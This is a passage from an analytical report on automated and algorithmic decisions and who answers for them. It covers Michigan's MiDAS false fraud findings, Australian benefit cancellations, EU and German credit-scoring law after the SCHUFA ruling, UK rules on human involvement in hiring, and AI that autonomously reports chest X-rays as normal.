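Abraham and Szor no longer treat mistaken identity as the central problem. They conclude from the testimony that the killing of civilians was intentional, and that the presence of a marked man in a house was almost incidental. One officer told them that he had approved strikes after hearing families go about their evening, because he understood that "the objective is to destroy". If they are right, the ratings gave commanders a reason to record for strikes they already wanted, rather than misleading them about whom they were entitled to kill. The IDF rejects that account entirely. Records of the ratings, the cutoffs and the time spent on each target would help settle the matter, but the army holds them. More soldiers could also come forward, though perhaps not soon. Haberler's *Naza belgeselinde 24 İsrailli asker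 Gazze'de yapay zeka destekli hedeflemeyi anlattı* (2026) reports that Netanyahu has ordered officials to identify those who spoke in the film.

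## Fraud findings that no official made in Michigan

According to the Israeli officers, a person approved each target in Gaza, however briefly. The stakes were much lower at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, but the agency went further in removing its staff from the decision. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it issued about 22,000 fraud findings made by a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), rather than by an official. A state review later found about 93 per cent of them wrong.

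MiDAS applied branching rules known as logic trees and did not score anyone. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Its nearest equivalent to a cutoff was the deadline for answering a questionnaire. If someone had not answered after 10 or 14 days, the agency's records listed them as having intentionally deceived the state.

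### From a mismatch to lost wages

The process began when MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and what a person had told the agency. Some mismatches existed only because the system averaged a person's income over a whole quarter and "spread" it across every week, a method described in an earlier opinion from the same District Court. Suppose someone earned $800 a week for six weeks and then lost her job. Spreading the $4,800 over 13 weeks gives about $369 a week, so she would appear to have had income in the seven weeks for which she had truthfully reported none. Khadija Cole, who later sued, received a notice saying that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014.

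MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen to deal with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the logic tree led to a finding that the person had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person had indicated that any false information was unintentional, and the program had no way to test what anyone had intended.

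MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. The notices demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's demand was for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then arranged to intercept the person's tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

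### Silence as proof

An agency that can't confirm someone's earnings because they haven't replied might reasonably delay a payment until they do. But fraud requires intent, and not replying is poor evidence of intent unless the person has read the question and knows what will happen if they ignore it.

Many people probably hadn't read the questionnaire. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts that former claimants had little reason to open, and state law at the time let it pursue cases up to six years old. Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and her questionnaire came almost a year later. Other people had moved. In November 2014 the post office returned a notice that the agency had sent to Michelle Davison. She phoned in December and gave a new address, but the agency never resent the questionnaire. About two weeks after her call, it sent a finding of fraud to the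 new address.

Those who did open the form read that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim". The agency listed the penalties for fraud and warned that, without a reply, it would decide on the "available information", but it didn't say what it suspected or that it would treat silence as fraud. In its 2021 opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan contrasted this with an older form, in which the agency had told one man that his employer's evidence would "result in misrepresentation (FRAUD)". The agency adopted the vaguer wording just as it made the consequences of not replying automatic.

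Failure to reply is stronger evidence of fraud when people have received a clear warning, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one in ten people with mismatched records has lied, and 70 per cent of the liars fail to reply. If 60 per cent of honest people also fail to reply because they never see the form, silence raises the chance of fraud only from 10 per cent to about 11.5 per cent. If every honest person gets a clear warning and only 10 per cent of them fail to reply, silence raises it to about 44 per cent. Even then, more than half of the people who failed to reply would be honest, so the agency would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

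This resembled a veto design, except that the objection had to come from the accused, who might not know there was anything to object to.

### What the state's review counted

The 93 per cent figure seems sound, although a federal appeals court named the wrong source for it in 2019. The court attributed it to the state's Auditor General, but the plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that they had taken their figures from news articles. Those articles referred to a review by the state, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93 per cent of the cases reviewed by then. According to the trade publication Government Technology, the agency acknowledged that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people when it ran without human backup, which fits 93 per cent of 22,000.

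The review's error rate is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all benefit claims that MiDAS handled badly. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said she switched off the automatic findings after staff told her that MiDAS was labelling matters such as late filing as fraud. The review also can't show how much real fraud the system missed. But a fraud finding triggered the penalty, and only about 7 per cent of those findings were right. Under the cost formula in the first section, penalising everyone with a fraud finding makes sense only if punishing an innocent person is less than about a thirteenth as bad as missing a fraud.

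The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which, according to Government Technology, a person had played some part. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency reported that it had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year. It finished in August 2017, having reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, according to the Michigan broadcaster WKAR (2017). The state was refunding $20.8 million, and it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people a month earlier.

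| Findings of fraud | Number of cases | Share found wrong or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | About 22,000 | 93% |
| Some human part, reviewed in early 2017 | Part of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Final total, people who had not appealed | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The groups don't add up exactly, and the final total may include most of the fully automatic cases. If it includes all of them, the state reversed roughly 59 per cent of the remaining cases, somewhat more than the figure from early 2017.

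Findings with some human involvement were wrong much less often, but the comparison isn't a fair test. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, and an employee who only opened a file could count as involved. Staff also used the same logic trees as the computer, which required a finding of fraud when someone didn't reply. An official who followed that rule would have made the same mistake, which probably helps explain why about half of the findings with human involvement were also wrong.

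### Nobody to ask

The notice explained the accusation of fraud only by saying that "your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". If the person hadn't replied, the "actions" were that failure to reply. In a fully automatic case, an official could have explained the rule but couldn't have given the agency's reasons for thinking this person had lied, because nobody there had formed a view about them.

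The agency had written the logic trees, and the software company FAST Enterprises had coded them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against using the trees for fraud because a finding needed "competent material and substantial evidence". The agency used them anyway, and once they were running, no one had to agree to them again. It's unclear whether Geskey gave his advice to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both.

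The staff who dealt with the fraud findings had jobs that didn't include reviewing them. The head of the debt collection unit testified that she had no part in deciding whether claims were fraudulent and no power to stop collection. When people phoned her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency didn't transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. Another unit prepared files for state lawyers to use against debtors in bankruptcy, but it had no procedure for checking whether a finding was valid.

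Even the agency's witnesses had trouble establishing who had decided a case. The word "batch" in a file meant that MiDAS had moved the case from one stage to the next. Kristen Mendyk's file used that word for the steps that took her cases from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. The official the agency chose to testify about the file nevertheless said that an examiner had made the findings.

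Both the questionnaires and the findings carried Moffet-Massey's name under the words "authorized by". She became director in April 2014, when MiDAS was already running, and had the final say over its forms and rules. In that sense someone had authorised the findings, much as the Israeli army had reportedly approved whole lists of targets in advance. But Michigan law required the agency to appoint representatives to "promptly examine claims and make a determination of the facts", and the director's approval of a form could not replace that examination.

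The US Labor Department told her in September 2015 that an automated system could not make findings of fraud. By then she had switched off the feature, but she replied that her agency had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation that November.

### The defence

The officials and companies had better arguments than you would expect from the error rate. People who collected benefits had agreed to keep their addresses up to date or check their online accounts. They could appeal to an administrative law judge and eventually to a court. Someone had logged into Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she accepted that she had probably seen the documents, though she didn't know whether she had read them. Mendyk admitted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The District Court dismissed the claim of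 a fifth plaintiff, Hyon Pak, because he had received and answered the older, clearer forms and staff had worked on his case.

FAST said that it had built what the agency ordered and that no law at the time prohibited automatic findings. CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project, said it had only advised and had no power to set policy. It had suggested a clearer questionnaire and recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review. Under that plan, an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier than objecting, as with the Home Office tool.

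But it also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination because it is viewed as too punitive". That reluctance was an informal safeguard, since employees who thought the penalty harsh wanted good evidence before imposing it. According to the court, the state also relied on CSG's expertise to write the specification for MiDAS, which called for automatic decisions when people failed to reply.

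### Who was responsible and who paid

The first federal lawsuit over MiDAS, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement, which the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

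Cahoo and the others sued officials and contractors for damages, arguing that the agency had denied them due process. This constitutional guarantee generally requires the government to tell people what it accuses them of, and let them answer, before it takes their property. To decide how much process is due, American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. The District Court thought this an easy case, because unemployed people may need benefits for food and rent, while adding the reason for suspicion to a form would have cost the state little. In 2021 it held that the questionnaires were inadequate and that Moffet-Massey, Geskey, FAST and CSG had to face trial.

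Two years earlier, the federal appeals court had refused to let officials blame the software, saying that "MiDAS did not create itself". But in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, published by FindLaw, the same court granted Moffet-Massey and Geskey qualified immunity, the protection that the Kentucky detective had sought. By then, the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had pursued them over money already paid, months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. No earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful, so the officials were not liable. The court didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional. Claims against FAST and CSG remained pending, but SAS, the software company in the case's title, was no longer a defendant.

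People who sued the state itself did better. The agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. That September, three weeks after he sued, it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money. Even a timely protest, then, did not guarantee a hearing before the state collected.

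The agency argued in its *Supplemental Brief* (2021) that people had other remedies and that courts should not create a new right to damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, four to three. It held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates the state constitution, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy or that this case didn't justify one.

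In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). That averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The group was small compared with the 44,000 reversed cases, perhaps partly because people had only six months after losing money to give notice of a claim. Karl Williams, one of Bauserman's original co-plaintiffs, lost his claim because he missed that deadline. The state paid the settlement, and no official had to pay damages in either case.

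### Cancelled benefits in Australia

In Australia, officials took part in stopping people's benefits but made only half of the decision the law required. The Targeted Compliance Framework requires job seekers to apply for work and attend appointments in return for income support. Repeated failures lead to penalties. The third penalty is cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

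Until April 2022, an official who found that someone had no reasonable excuse for the final failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. But nobody changed the software, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the system still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

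This happened to 964 people before the government paused such cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 lost their payments automatically after the pause, under a related provision. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found the 964 cancellations unlawful because neither an official nor a program had considered whether cancellation was appropriate. Automation alone did not make them unlawful, since Australian law allows computer programs to make some benefit decisions. Michigan's rule was faulty from the start, whereas the Australian rule had matched the law until the law changed.

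The employment department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automatic process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting was "critically important". The department replied that it intended no change to existing processes. Later quality checks were unlikely to reveal the mistake because both bodies assumed that the process matched the law.

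Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, and the department received draft legal advice in March 2024, but it did not stop the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had left job seekers to bear the risk of unlawful decisions. The department said the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, but it accepted all of the report's recommendations in its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). One was to issue digital protections for job seekers, which Parliament had required in the same 2022 law but the department had not yet put in place.

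## When courts treat a score as the decision

In Michigan, a single agency ran the software and imposed the penalties. Credit decisions usually involve two companies. A credit agency calculates how likely someone is to repay, and a bank refuses the loan. The agency can say that it only supplied a number, and the bank can say that it also considered other things, so neither admits to making an automated decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating the score can itself be the decision.

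### A score of 85.96 per cent

The case began in July 2018, when a woman known in the proceedings as OQ asked the German lender TeamBank for €5,000. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the credit agency SCHUFA scored her at 85.96 per cent. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments and she had met her mortgage commitments. SCHUFA, a private company, holds records on about 68 million people and handles some 320,000 credit inquiries a day.

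If OQ's score of 86 per cent was a calibrated probability of repayment, about 14 in 100 applicants like OQ would fail to repay. By the cost formula in the first section, refusing all such applicants is cheaper for the bank if a default costs it more than about six times what it loses by turning away a good customer. That is plausible for a loan of this size, since a default can cost thousands of euros and a good customer may pay only a few hundred in interest.

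The refusal may therefore have made commercial sense, but OQ couldn't check whether she belonged in that group. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse accepted SCHUFA's position in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

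### Why calculating the score counts as deciding

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

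The prohibition in Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Whether the score had a significant effect depended on the bank, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency makes an automated decision by producing it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

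A narrower reading would have made it hard for applicants to find out how their scores were calculated. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but only from whoever made it. If the bank alone had made the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to give OQ that information. The bank might have had to, but it generally couldn't have done so, because banks don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

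The ruling also limits what a bank can achieve by having an employee sign the refusal. If the court had looked only at the bank, that signature might have taken the whole process outside Article 22. But the court looked at the agency, where no person assesses the applicant, so the employee's involvement matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

### What explanation a person is owed

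In February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Viennese court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

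In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the woman who had been scored was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula and a year's worth of comparable scores. The CJEU thought neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand their own case from either. It suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell an applicant that two credit cards instead of five would have raised the score from 86 to 91. Someone with only two cards would then know that the agency had the wrong data.

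An agency can't refuse access simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

An explanation of this kind helps people find errors in their data and challenge the result, but it doesn't show how well the score predicts repayment. An agency could clearly explain a poor method, so an applicant would still need repayment figures for people with similar scores to know how much weight her score deserved.

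### Germany after the ruling

OQ's own case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in her favour in late 2025. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, rank them by influence, and explain why 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk, but it can keep its formulas secret. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of many factors, alongside income and existing debts. The court still found TeamBank's reliance on the score sufficient, noting that the bank had developed a special scoring model for these loans and requested the score for every application. The court permitted an appeal.

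Other German courts disagreed about how far the CJEU's ruling went. In April 2025, two regional courts in Bavaria reached opposite results. LG München II dismissed a claim in *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025), holding that nobody is owed an explanation of a scoring method unless there is an automated decision under Article 22, and that the company could rely on trade secrecy. LG Bayreuth, in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), ordered an agency to explain which data affected a score and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy was no obstacle. An appeal court handling a case from Memmingen took a narrow view in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025). It regarded producing a score as purely internal, and said courts must examine in each case whether a lender's decision depended on the score. The case-by-case examination follows from the CJEU's ruling, but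 treating the score as purely internal is hard to reconcile with that ruling once the agency has sent the score to a bank.

In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025), Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, points out that people can't find out which rules apply to their own credit scores without going to court. What an agency owes an applicant depends on how a lender later uses the score, which the applicant can't see. The federation wants the law to presume that lenders rely heavily on scores unless a lender shows otherwise. That seems sensible, since only the lender has the evidence.

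Parliament has since passed a new law on scoring. The old provision regulated the use of scores but not their production, so the Wiesbaden court doubted that it could authorise what SCHUFA does. The replacement, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, covers both. It appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report that set 20 November 2026 as its starting date, and the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) shows that the law was promulgated in May. In the committee's text, agencies may not base scores on:

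- addresses, names, age or sex;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- data from social networks;
- sensitive data such as health or religion.

On request, an agency must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weight of the most influential ones, who received the score, and how informative that particular score is for a lender. Anyone affected by a decision based on a score can contest the decision and have a person decide. These duties depend on the score's purpose and don't require proof that a lender relied on it, which is close to what the consumer federation wanted.

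Industry groups objected to earlier drafts. Bitkom (2026), which represents digital companies, argued that the proposal would fail to create legal certainty and objected in particular to the absolute ban on address data. In *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), the credit agency CRIF considered parts of a 2024 draft contrary to EU law. According to a document from the Bavarian state parliament (Bayerischer Landtag), the adopted rule largely matches that draft, so CRIF's objection may come up again in court. SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method in March 2026 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). When announcing it, SCHUFA said people would be able to work out their own scores from twelve published criteria.

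Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but EU lawmakers had not approved the proposal when the Wiesbaden court ruled. The German law that the Bundestag passed in April 2026 still builds on the existing Article 22.

### How much reliance is strong

The CJEU did not specify how often a lender must follow a score for the score itself to count as a decision. It referred to a lender that "draws strongly" on a score and to a score that plays "a determining role". These are not quite the same, since a lender can draw strongly on a score and still be willing to overrule it. The phrase "in almost all cases" described the facts before the court, so it is unclear whether following the score in 80 per cent of cases would have been enough.

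A bank's refusal rate is also a poor measure of how much it relies on a score. Suppose two banks each refuse 960 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. The first would have refused 900 of those 960 on income and debts alone, so the score changed 60 outcomes. The second would have refused only 300 of its 960 without the score, so the score changed 660. An outsider who sees only the refusal rates would think both banks relied on the score equally.

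As with the Home Office tool, a regulator could tell the two apart by having staff re-decide a sample of old cases without seeing the scores. It could also compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff, because somebody who scores 85.9 is otherwise much like somebody who scores 86.1. If a bank with a cutoff of 86 refuses 15 per cent of the people just above it and 95 per cent of those just below, the score is deciding most of those cases. A jump from 15 to 20 per cent would suggest that the bank treats the score as one factor among many, as TeamBank said it did. Both tests require the lender's records, which is another reason to make the lender prove that it does not rely heavily on the score.

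### A letter that was not a decision

Five years before the SCHUFA ruling, an Australian court dealt with the opposite problem. A taxpayer wanted to hold a public body to something its computer had produced, and the body replied that no one had made a decision.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. An officer named Celantano spoke to both men, typed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter, in the name of a Deputy Commissioner, said that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, about $318,000 less than he owed, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later agreed to cancel only a very small part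 of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges sided with the tax office. They held that making a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel so much, and he had not meant the letter to deal with it. The two judges accepted that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one and that the outcome might seem unfair, but they thought such cases would be rare.

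Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. He said the expectation that a human mental process lies behind a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown a letter by saying its officer had meant something else. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court declined to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success. The journal article *‘It is a bad look’* takes its title from a senior tax officer's remark about the refusal to cancel the interest.

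The European and Australian judgments are compatible because the first concerns data protection and the second concerns whether an official had used a power to cancel interest. The Australian majority also accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every issue, and some Australian statutes expressly treat a computer's output as an agency's decision. But the two approaches affect the person concerned very differently, depending on whether the output is good or bad for them.

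| Output that nobody considered | If a decision needs a human conclusion | If the output can itself be a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, such as Pintarich's letter | The agency can disown it | The person has a basis for holding the agency to it |
| Unfavourable, such as a refusal or a fraud finding | The person can argue that it has no legal force | Rules on reasons, review and human intervention can apply |

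Requiring a human conclusion would have helped people in Michigan, who could have argued that a fraud finding made overnight by a computer did not count as a finding. It would have done little for OQ, because a bank needs no legal power to refuse a loan. She needed somebody to be responsible for the score, so a ruling that SCHUFA had made no decision would not have helped her.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

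British law takes a third approach, based on what the person in the process did. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Act also relaxed the prohibition on such decisions, so organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

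The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, explains what makes involvement meaningful. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

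This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks don't count. A monthly check on a sample, like the finance director's in the first section, may be good quality control, but it leaves the unchecked cases fully automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either.

The ICO excludes simple rules that a person has fixed in advance, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept. A manager may have chosen a lender's cutoff in advance too, but the lender compares it with a score that evaluates the applicant, and the ICO treats such evaluations as decisions. Its example is a lettings platform that automatically blocks people from renting expensive homes after analysing their past behaviour.

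Most of these criteria concern things an organisation can put in writing, such as authority and training. It is much harder to establish whether the person really considered the case, as the dispute over the Home Office tools shows.

### Hiring tools that rejected people

Many employers use software that scores how well each candidate fits a job. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, published in 2026, the regulator reports that most employers thought these tools merely supported their decisions. They said that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates themselves, but the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions.

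Managers gave high-scoring candidates proper attention but were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring ones. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. Although trained to review everyone, the manager studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore go through legally different processes, depending on their scores.

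Written procedures and training would not have revealed this, since both called for managers to review everyone. An average review time could also mislead. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 60 green candidates and five seconds on each of 300 red ones averages about 1 minute 45 seconds, which might look like a brief but real review of everyone. An employer would have to measure review times separately for each colour.

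### Does the test catch useful sorting?

Employers could reasonably object that these rules penalise them for using software to save time. Reading 300 red applications at five minutes each takes 25 hours. If the software is good and only six of those candidates deserve an interview, the manager spends more than four hours finding each one. A small firm might well prefer to advertise the job again.

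The ICO accepts that such tools make recruitment more efficient, and it lets employers reject people automatically, without reading every application, if they apply the legal safeguards. If 30 of the 300 red candidates then challenge their rejection, a manager needs two and a half hours to read their applications, instead of 25 hours to read all 300. This works only if rejected candidates find out that software turned them down and believe a challenge is worth making. Michigan's unread notices suggest that many would not respond, and those who do may not be the ones the software misjudged.

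Some sorting shouldn't count as a decision. If a manager reads every application carefully and a score only sets the order, the software affects how long applicants wait and perhaps how tired the manager is when reading their applications. But if the manager stops once ten interview places are full, everyone further down is rejected because of their score. An employer can tell which is happening by counting the unopened applications.

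The objection is stronger in the EU, where an automatic rejection with a significant effect is unlawful unless the automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An employer there that admits its score is a decision must meet one of these conditions. It therefore has more reason than a British employer to maintain that a manager decides, even when the manager has only glanced at the colour.

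## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, can issue the final report on a chest X-ray before any doctor has seen the image. It does so only when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and passes every other image to a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans. Oxipit had European certification for this use by July 2022. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, it was the first certificate for a fully autonomous program in medical imaging.

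Hospitals have good reason to want AI to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that Britain is 30 per cent short of radiologists and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. In that backlog, a patient with early lung cancer may be waiting behind dozens of people with healthy lungs.

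### Choosing the cutoff

The sensitivity of such a program is the share of abnormal images that it passes to a radiologist, and its specificity is the share of normal images that it clears. To set the cutoff, developers first decide what share of abnormal images the program may wrongly clear, perhaps 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. They can then run the program on images that radiologists have already labelled, and raise the cutoff until no more than that share of the abnormal images scores above it. The program then clears whatever normal images still score above the cutoff, even if they are a small share of the total.

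*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), an early Danish study, tested a commercial program on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. Three radiologists had judged 1,100 of the images abnormal and 429 normal. The program identified 1,090 of the abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent. It cleared 120 of the normal images, which was 28 per cent of the normal images but less than 8 per cent of the total.

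The program's sensitivity of 99.1 per cent is the share of abnormal images that it flagged. Of the 130 images it cleared, 10, or 1 in 13, were abnormal. Only one of the ten was critical, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes it as a subtle sign of pneumonia. The hospitals' own radiology reports had identified 72.3 per cent of the abnormal images. Some of that gap may come from harmless findings that a radiologist saw but didn't write down, because the study counted any abnormality. The gap was narrower for critical findings, at 99.8 per cent for the program and 93.5 per cent for the reports.

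The same group compared three cutoffs in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), this time counting images with only harmless findings as normal. The number of misses in the table is calculated from the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Normal images cleared (of 730) | Abnormal images missed (of 1,231) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 |
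| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 |

Moving from 99.9 to 99 per cent clears 165 more normal images but adds about 11 misses, or 15 images cleared for each miss. Moving on to 98 per cent clears 41 more and adds about 13 misses, or roughly 3 for each. By the cost formula in the first section, the second step makes sense only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as reading a normal image needlessly. That is hard to believe when a needless reading takes a few minutes. Even the first step looks doubtful if every miss matters. But many don't, and a radiologist would have overlooked some of them too. The radiology reports in this study missed 158 abnormal images.

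However, the program's mistakes were worse on average. When the researchers loosened the cutoff until the program missed as many images as the radiologists' reports did, 27 of its misses were critical, against 14 for the reports. At sensitivities of 95.4 per cent and above, the program had no more critical misses than the reports. In RSNA's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributed the difference to radiologists' knowledge of the patient's situation, which the program lacks. He concluded that a program issuing normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

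The strictest setting is also the hardest to verify, because its sensitivity of 99.9 per cent reflects a single miss among 1,231 abnormal images. One more miss would double the measured miss rate.

### Results from hospitals and clinics

More recent studies use many more images. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) followed another company's program for a year at five NHS hospital sites in the United Kingdom. In this silent trial, the program ran in the background without affecting anyone's care. It rated 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05 per cent of *all* the X-rays. Among the X-rays that would have gone without a radiologist's reading, it was 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400.

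A test of ChestLink on local X-rays in Birmingham found a similar rate. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says the program cleared 9,821 images that doctors had also called normal. Its results differed from the doctors' on another 426, and 15 of those differences were clinically significant. Both studies identified misses by comparing the program's results with existing reports, so neither could count a finding that the program and the doctor had both overlooked.

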